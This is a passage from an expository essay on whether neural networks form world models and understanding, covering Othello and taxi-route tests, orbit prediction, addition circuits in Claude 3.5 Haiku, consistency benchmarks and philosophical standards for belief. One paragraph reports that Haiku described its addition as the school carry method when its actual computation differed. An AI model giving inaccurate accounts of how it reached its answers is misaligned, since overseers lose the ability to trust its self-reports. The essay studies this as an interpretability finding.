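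- **Distinction.** The two sequences lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first sequence but not the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that really is valid only after the first.

#### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned the start and end points of New York taxi rides into turn-by-turn directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on the shortest routes, on the routes that were shortest after they randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, or on random walks through the city.

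| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered streets | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two models nearly always produced legal turns, and a probe could usually recover the current location from their internal states, but they rarely treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. The random-walk model did so about half the time, and it distinguished different places almost perfectly.

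Some of the low scores may come from a mismatch between the training and the test. A model trained only on shortest routes should give a roundabout turn a low probability, but the distinction test counts that turn as valid. This mismatch doesn't explain the compression scores as easily, because two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, should have the same best continuation. But the compression test is strict. If the model gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other, the pair fails because the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and rules for accepting a turn. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that needs no such threshold.

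Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. The random-walk model's map included streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over others. When they instead used correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not explain the flaws in the model's map.

The practical effect appears when the models are forced to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model had a compression score of only 0.50, but it still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. A model can therefore navigate well even if it fails to treat equivalent routes alike.

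#### The two Othello networks

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of OthelloGPT. The version trained on championship games usually failed to recognise that two openings led to the same board, and it stopped playing reliably as soon as they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after such changes. The championship games were both less varied and far fewer (about 112,000, compared with 20 million), so the comparison doesn't show whether variety or quantity mattered more.

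The version trained on random games is also the kind of network in which Lin and colleagues found the many narrow rules. A large enough collection of local rules can treat equivalent boards consistently, so passing the compression and distinction tests is not evidence of a single reusable mechanism. Failing is more informative, because if a network responds differently to two sequences that lead to the same state, its output depends on something besides that state.

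#### Logic puzzles and larger models

In a third setting, language models solved puzzles about who sits where from clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state here is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the clues so far.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
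| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The larger model in each family solved more puzzles. The larger Llama was also much better at distinguishing states and slightly better at compression, though the compression difference could be noise. Of these two scores, the larger Qwen improved only on compression. GPT-4 solved essentially every puzzle and Qwen 1.5 72B solved 88%, but GPT-4's compression score was no higher. Accuracy and consistency can therefore rise at different rates, though these models date from 2024 or earlier and their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

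### Planetary orbits

A network might behave consistently on its training task without having learned anything it can apply to other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving trained networks new tasks that depend on the same underlying state. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

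In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, because he had found that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force depend only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. The network clearly had not learned a general notion of force that it could apply to the new task. It may not have learned five separate laws either, since a search for a formula will return something odd whenever the predictions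 fit no simple rule.

They found a similar problem in Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different games leading to the same board got the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than one without that training (0.71). The Othello-trained networks tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one.

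This is compatible with the probes' accuracy, because a network could encode every disc and still rely mostly on which moves are legal when it learns a new task. A probe tests whether the board is encoded anywhere in the activations, while a new task with few examples shows which distinctions the network picks up most readily.

#### A reply about design

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the orbit network failed because of how it received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network's vectors for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins. Even after training, the vectors reflected the bins' positions only roughly (R² of 0.86), so the network would have had trouble working out distances.

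Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

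The reason is easy to see from the equations of motion. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic, so it mainly has to compute the acceleration. A network given 100 positions can fit the ellipse and continue it, which gave more accurate predictions. The long-history network had therefore learned a compact and useful description of orbits, although not Newton's. Researchers who look for only one structure may mistake a different orderly structure for disorder.

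The reply doesn't overturn the 2025 result, because Liu and colleagues used probes and did not test whether their networks could apply the force to a new task. Their simulations were also simpler, with the same strength of gravity in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Their results do show that design can matter more than size. In a simplified version of the problem, widening the token vectors improved the map of positions only up to about eight dimensions. With 7,000 bins, increasing the width from 32 to 768 helped little and may have made the map worse, while reducing the number of bins to 128 improved it a great deal.

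### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is another task with known rules, and Lindsey and colleagues traced how a widely used language model does it. At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead reaches 95 by two paths that run side by side:

1. *Rough size.* Some features respond to numbers of roughly the right size. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn activates one for a sum near 92.
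2. *Last digit.* Other features respond to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. They activate a "6 + 9" feature, which acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough path just has to be close enough to rule out 85 and 105.

Critics of representational optimism can point out that the model adds by combining memorised digit pairs with approximate sizes, and has no single procedure that would obviously work for numbers of any length. Optimists can reply that the model reuses parts of this method widely. The "6 + 9" feature, for example, also works in academic citations and astronomical tables. In one table, a measurement period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one will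 end at minute 45.

The model can also use the result of an addition in different ways. Given (4 + 5) × 3, its features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to output "9", but the rest of the expression also causes it to use 9 as an intermediate step, and it outputs 27.

Each side is therefore right about a different property. The method combines several partial procedures, but the model has not learned it separately for every context. The two paths are only weak evidence of fracture, because they do different jobs. As one reader of the Othello post noted, computer circuits that add numbers quickly also split the work into many small parallel operations.

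When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its reply was the school method of carrying the 1. But they found the same two paths here, so the reply did not match how it had computed the sum. Asking a model about its methods is therefore an unreliable way to learn how it is organised. Lindsey and colleagues studied addition in a single model, so their work doesn't show whether larger models combine fewer partial procedures or reuse them more.

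### Consistent answers across languages, wordings and attempts

For most questions people ask chatbots, researchers can't list the correct internal states, but they can check whether a model gives the same answer when the language or wording changes. Inconsistent answers show that something besides the question's meaning affected the output, but not where in the model this happened. A model can go wrong as late as its last layers, as LLaMA2 did with the capital of Canada. Consistent answers are even less conclusive, because a model may have memorised the same answer separately for each language or wording.

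The evidence that consistency rises with size is limited. In *LiveCLKTBench*, the best direct comparison across languages, the benefit of size shrank as models grew. Manev tested four models from different families, so the effect of size can't be separated from other differences between them. GPT-5's performance dropped after harmless changes to the wording of its instructions, which shows that the problem persists in a strong model but not whether it is worse in weaker ones.

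Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured consistency in 18 more recent models. The test's 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the versions in a group. Across all the models, the gap between solving a group at least sometimes and solving it reliably ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

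Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. A score of 86% therefore doesn't show that a model uses different mechanisms for different versions of a question, because a single mechanism that occasionally fails could also produce that score.

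The choice of questions affects the result too. Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so the test contains more weak spots than a random set of easy questions would. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors. A model may miscount steaming mugs because it fails to detect the steam, even if it has a unified concept of a mug.

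The stronger models were generally more reliable, which fits the optimists' expectation that models become less inconsistent as they improve. But the study compares companies' leading models with their faster, smaller ones, which differ in training as well as size. Even a controlled comparison would not address Kumar and colleagues' point about broader coverage.

Two other lines of research use the word "coherence" for properties of behaviour. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that language models have coherent values, meaning that their choices between outcomes fit together. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, where it makes the same mistake each time, and variance, where its answers differ between attempts. It defines incoherence as the share of error that comes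 from variance, and reports that in a synthetic task this share came to dominate as models grew. The larger models could still be more consistent, because the share can rise while variance falls. If bias falls from 0.04 to 0.005 and variance from 0.01 to 0.005, for example, the share rises from 20% to 50%. Neither the consistency of a model's preferences nor its share of error from variance measures how it represents concepts. A table of memorised choices could have perfectly consistent preferences. And because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, a model's answers could vary even if it had a single clear representation of each option.

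## What the findings can say about understanding

Whether a network's internal organisation matters for understanding depends on what understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), illustrate this with two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and scores only 76%. Two scientists could agree on these facts and still disagree about which system understands falling objects better. One who thinks understanding consists of good performance would choose LOOK-UP, while one who thinks it consists of having the right internal model would choose EQUATION, because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time.

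Chen and colleagues call these the ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding. Interpretability results are direct evidence about whether a system understands on a model-based account, but at most indirect evidence on an ability-based account, for example by indicating how the system would perform on new questions.

### The argument for understanding

The favourable argument can be written in five steps:

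1. A model represents some concepts independently of wording and language.
2. These representations do causal work, because changing them changes the output accordingly.
3. The model reuses them in different contexts.
4. Understanding something means connecting its different appearances, and the facts about it, through a common representation or principle.
5. The model therefore understands some things to some degree.

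The antonym edits in Claude 3.5 Haiku are evidence for the claims about representation, causal role and reuse. Anthropic concludes that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages", which it says suggests a kind of universal "language of thought". In philosophy, a language of thought is an inner code with a grammar as well as a vocabulary, so a thinker who can represent "the dog bit the man" can also represent "the man bit the dog". Shared features are evidence of a common vocabulary. The edits also suggest some grammar, since the researchers could change the operation and the word separately, but finding the opposite of one word is among the simplest possible combinations. The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim only with its hedges ("sometimes", "a kind of").

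In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) link representations to understanding. They start from the view, common among philosophers, that to understand is to grasp connections, and they distinguish three grades of understanding.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. One example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input names it, describes it, mentions it in another language or shows a picture of it.

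*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts through facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. Some of these facts are fixed during training, but a model may also track facts that change, as OthelloGPT does with the board. Beckmann and Queloz projected the directions that linear probes use for OthelloGPT's 64 squares onto two dimensions, and the squares fell roughly into the rows and columns of a real board. They concede that the probing method may have produced part of this pattern, and they did not test whether the network uses it.

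*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. The main example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113, where 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle, like a clock with 113 hours, and adds the angles. It then scores each possible answer c roughly as

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

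where a and b are the numbers to add and the sum runs over five values of k, which sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The correct answer always gets the maximum of 1 from each term. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answers 12 and 14 would get 0.998, which is too close to be safe. With k = 2, they drop to 0.994, but 69 and 70 now get 0.998. Only 13 scores highest on every circle, so adding the five terms together separates it from the rest.

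Nanda and colleagues also switched off parts of the network at different points in training. They found that this general method formed while the network still relied on memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised ones.

The modular addition network is a convincing case of a network replacing many facts with one rule, but it was tiny and learned nothing else. The evidence for principled understanding is weaker in large language models. Beckmann and Queloz cite a circuit in Haiku that compares the number of characters written so far with the line width, but Haiku does ordinary addition by combining several partial methods. They also distinguish crystallised understanding, a rule learned in training, from fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new rule on the spot. The modular addition network shows only crystallised understanding.

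### The argument against

The unfavourable argument accepts many of the same experiments:

1. Understanding a subject requires a few principles that cover many cases.
2. Networks mostly rely on many narrow mechanisms working side by side.
3. Training preserves whatever helps prediction on the training data, whether or not it reflects how the subject works.
4. Networks therefore have a patchwork that fits familiar cases, not an understanding of the subject.

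The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a version of this argument in two essays from 2025. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she suggests that human understanding depends on world models that capture cause and effect and can be run to make predictions. She borrows a scale of world models from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who uses the solar system as an example. It rises from a table of stored answers to a map, then an orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets), and finally a simulator that calculates gravity. Only the simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell thinks language models' ability to track who does what in a story may be comparable to an orrery, but she knows of little evidence that the models have anything like a detailed simulator.

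Melanie Mitchell changed her mind about OthelloGPT twice, as she recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. The original nonlinear probes did not impress her, because a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to work out the board itself from a compressed list of moves. The success of linear probes did impress her, especially after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. She accepts that the network uses its encoding of the board. But the discovery of the network's many narrow rules made her doubt that the encoding is abstract, since rules tied to particular squares would not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

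Mitchell also suggests why scale might not help. People can't memorise enormous numbers of specific rules, and she guesses that our limited memory, speed and energy force us to find more general ones. A network with more parameters has less need to. Huh and colleagues expect the opposite, that larger networks favour simple solutions more strongly. The modular addition network fits Mitchell's guess in one respect, because it needed the constraint of weight decay to find the general rule, but that experiment did not vary the network's size.

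In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell argues that language models' uneven failures show that any world models they have "are not like ours". One example is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, and five of them are smaller than average. The kiwis' size doesn't change the total of 190, but the models that Apple researchers tested did much worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. These results date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models, but *Humanity's First Exam* found that newer, stronger models are still inconsistent on some easy questions.

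#### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, accepts that networks are often a patchwork but denies that this rules out understanding. On his definition, a system understands a property of something if four conditions hold:

- The system contains an adequate model of that thing.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to the thing itself.
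- The system can use the model to derive approximate predictions.

Freeborn separates tracking from memorising partly by compression. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) the number needed to state a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves out. The hypothesis captures a real pattern only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Storing all 12,769 sums modulo 113 in a table takes about 87,000 bits, at just under seven bits per answer, while storing the rule takes a tiny fraction of that. A compressed representation can still capture the wrong pattern, as when an image classifier relies on the background. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test, in which predictions should stay about the same when irrelevant details change. The kiwi problem is a test of this kind.

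Understanding by this definition comes in degrees, and Freeborn thinks networks often have some. What they usually lack is the unity of a good scientific theory, and he names five ways in which they fall short:

- Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject.
- They rely on a patchwork of local mappings instead of a few general principles.
- Small, irrelevant changes to an input can change their behaviour sharply.
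- They pick up regularities that exist only in the training data.
- They mix separate factors together, so that no part can be cleanly reused.

He argues that patchworks are common because a flexible network can form many of them, step-by-step training tends to reach them first, and little in training pushes the network to replace one that already predicts well. This explains why good performance doesn't guarantee unity, but the argument describes tendencies and doesn't estimate how fragmented any particular model is. His examples are small networks, and he says that language models need separate treatment because a model could understand language without understanding the world that language describes.

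### Four standards for a belief

Understanding is a broad notion, and it is easier to test whether a model has something like a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether a model's internal representation of a claim's truth is belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about subjects the model should know. This is not enough, because other properties coincide with truth in most datasets. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that appeared to detect truth, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

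*Coherence* requires that a model's belief in a claim stay the same when the claim is reworded, and that its beliefs fit together logically. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false. However, a representation of what most Westerners believe would mostly meet these requirements too, so coherence isn't enough to identify a representation of truth either.

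*Uniformity* requires that one method of reading beliefs work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence that models don't meet this requirement from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth could differ between positive and negated statements about cities.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces output. Suppose a researcher shifts a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for the rain, it was relying on that representation for its advice.

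Applying these standards to OthelloGPT means replacing sentences with claims about squares, such as "D4 is mine".

| Standard | OthelloGPT trained on random games |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Linear probes are more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards |
| Coherence | The network did well on tests of whether it treats different routes to the same board alike |
| Uniformity | The labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" work for all 64 squares, but each square has its own probe |
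| Use | Editing the encoding changes the predicted moves to fit the altered board |

The encoding does worst on uniformity, because the network deals only with Othello. The network's use of the encoding is also limited. Beckmann and Queloz report that Nanda and colleagues saw the network rely less on its board encoding in the last moves of a game, and the Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on new tasks tended to rely on which moves were legal instead of on the whole board. The encoding is therefore belief-like within a game of Othello, which is more than a successful probe alone would establish, but it does not amount to a general capacity for belief.

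### From similar models to a true picture of the world

Similarity scores compare how separately trained models arrange inputs, and an arrangement is true or false only once someone says what it stands for. Agreement between the models therefore doesn't by itself show that they have found the structure of reality, though some readers take it as a sign that they have. Suppose two models both place whales next to sharks. Their neighbour overlap is high, but the placement is correct if closeness stands for habitat and wrong if it stands for ancestry. Inferring truth from similarity requires something like Freeborn's bridge principles, which no similarity score supplies.

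Models can also agree because they share an error. Herrmann and Levinstein list properties that coincide with truth on ordinary test data, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Two models could converge on any of these and appear to have converged on truth. Comparing language models with vision models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since people chose both what to photograph and what to write about. Even when comparing colours, Huh and colleagues used a space designed to match human perception, not a physical measurement of light.

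Agreement between two models is better evidence of truth when researchers can check it against something independent of both. They can do this with Othello boards and planetary orbits, so we learn more about accuracy from those small experiments than from the much larger comparisons of pictures and captions.

### From a feature's label to a concept

Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly. But a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might be a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. Beckmann and Queloz therefore require that a Golden Gate Bridge feature respond strongly only to that bridge, and that the model use it to produce its output. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and Claude replied that it was the bridge when asked about its physical form.

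As with the antonym edits, this doesn't show how much the feature contributes at ordinary strength. Switching it off in normal conversations about the bridge would be a better test. The edited answer was also false, which points to some philosophers' further requirement that there be a difference between applying a concept correctly and incorrectly. Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière, who argue that training supplies this difference. Training selects internal states because they help with prediction, which gives those states a function they can fail to perform.

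The tools add their own uncertainty. Learned dictionaries can split or merge concepts. Beckmann and Queloz also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues whose title states that sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialised transformers. If an untrained network also yields features with plausible labels, the labels alone are weak evidence of learned concepts. Features that have passed tests of specificity and causal effect provide much better evidence, but researchers have run such tests on only a small share of the millions of features they have found.

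### From one circuit to a whole model

Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. It also says that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours to analyse. The published circuits are a small, non-random sample.

A circuit that works correctly may also fail to determine the model's answer. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix of mechanisms", and describe two studies from 2025 in which researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements sound plausible, sometimes override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than a valid argument that apples are fruits. Someone who examined only the logical circuit would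 overestimate how well the model reasons.

Some methods cover more of the model at once. Merullo and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's average loss rises when its weights change slightly. Weights that matter for many different inputs affect this average more than weights that matter for only a few. Removing the weights with little effect made the model worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning. This is evidence that general and narrow mechanisms coexist across a whole model and are partly separable, but it does not show which kind of mechanism produced a particular answer.

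### From disorder to absence of understanding

If a patchwork of mechanisms ruled out understanding, it might rule out human understanding too. Freeborn argues that much of human understanding is piecemeal. People catch balls, find their way home, play chess and learn to speak without deriving what they do from a few general principles. Mitchell agrees that people probably use a mix of heuristics and abstract models, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent.

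Results from brain recordings are similar. In the monkeys that Bernardi and colleagues studied, one part of the prefrontal cortex failed the test of abstraction for context shortly after a neighbouring area had passed it. Someone who examined only the area that failed might have concluded that the monkeys had no abstract representation of context. As for the standard of uniformity, nobody has a single method for reading all of a person's beliefs from the brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside language models because the models' behaviour is a poor guide to belief, and they accept that many theories of belief require no particular internal representation.

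Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice when a rule of thumb misleads them, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. They regard this striving for fewer principles as the mark of mature understanding and find little sign of it in language models. The difference may be real, but they compare people at their best, such as Einstein describing the aim of science, with the typical workings of a model. People often fail to override their rules of thumb too. A fair test would give people and models the same unfamiliar problems and measure how often each corrects a misleading first answer.

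Disorder inside a network is therefore a reason to expect failures on unfamiliar cases. But it doesn't show that the network understands nothing, since by that standard a person who can play chess but can't explain how would understand nothing about chess.

### Disagreements about fact and about the word

Beckmann and Queloz describe OthelloGPT as a clear case of state-of-the-world understanding, while Mitchell doubts that it has an abstract world model. Both accept that the network encodes the board, uses this encoding and relies on many local rules. They disagree mostly about how general a representation must be to count as a world model, and to a lesser extent about facts that an experiment could settle.

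| Question | Disagreement about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would OthelloGPT learn to play on a 10 × 10 board faster than an untrained network? | Fact | Training both and comparing them |
| Do larger models rely on fewer, more general mechanisms? | Fact | Repeating the same edits on models of several sizes trained on the same text |
| Does a set of local rules that tracks the board count as a world model? | The word | Agreeing on a definition |
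| Does understanding require conscious experience or a body? | The word | Philosophical argument, since no result about features or circuits bears on it |

Surveys of opinion do not separate what people expect models to be able to do from what they count as understanding. Mitchell cites a 2022 survey in which researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Two people who expected exactly the same abilities from future models could have given opposite answers because they defined "non-trivial" differently.

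How we define understanding matters in practice because people trust a system more when they believe it understands. But whatever definition it uses, a hospital that wants to predict whether a model will handle an unusual patient correctly needs to know whether the mechanism behind the model's answers in common cases would also produce its answer for that patient.
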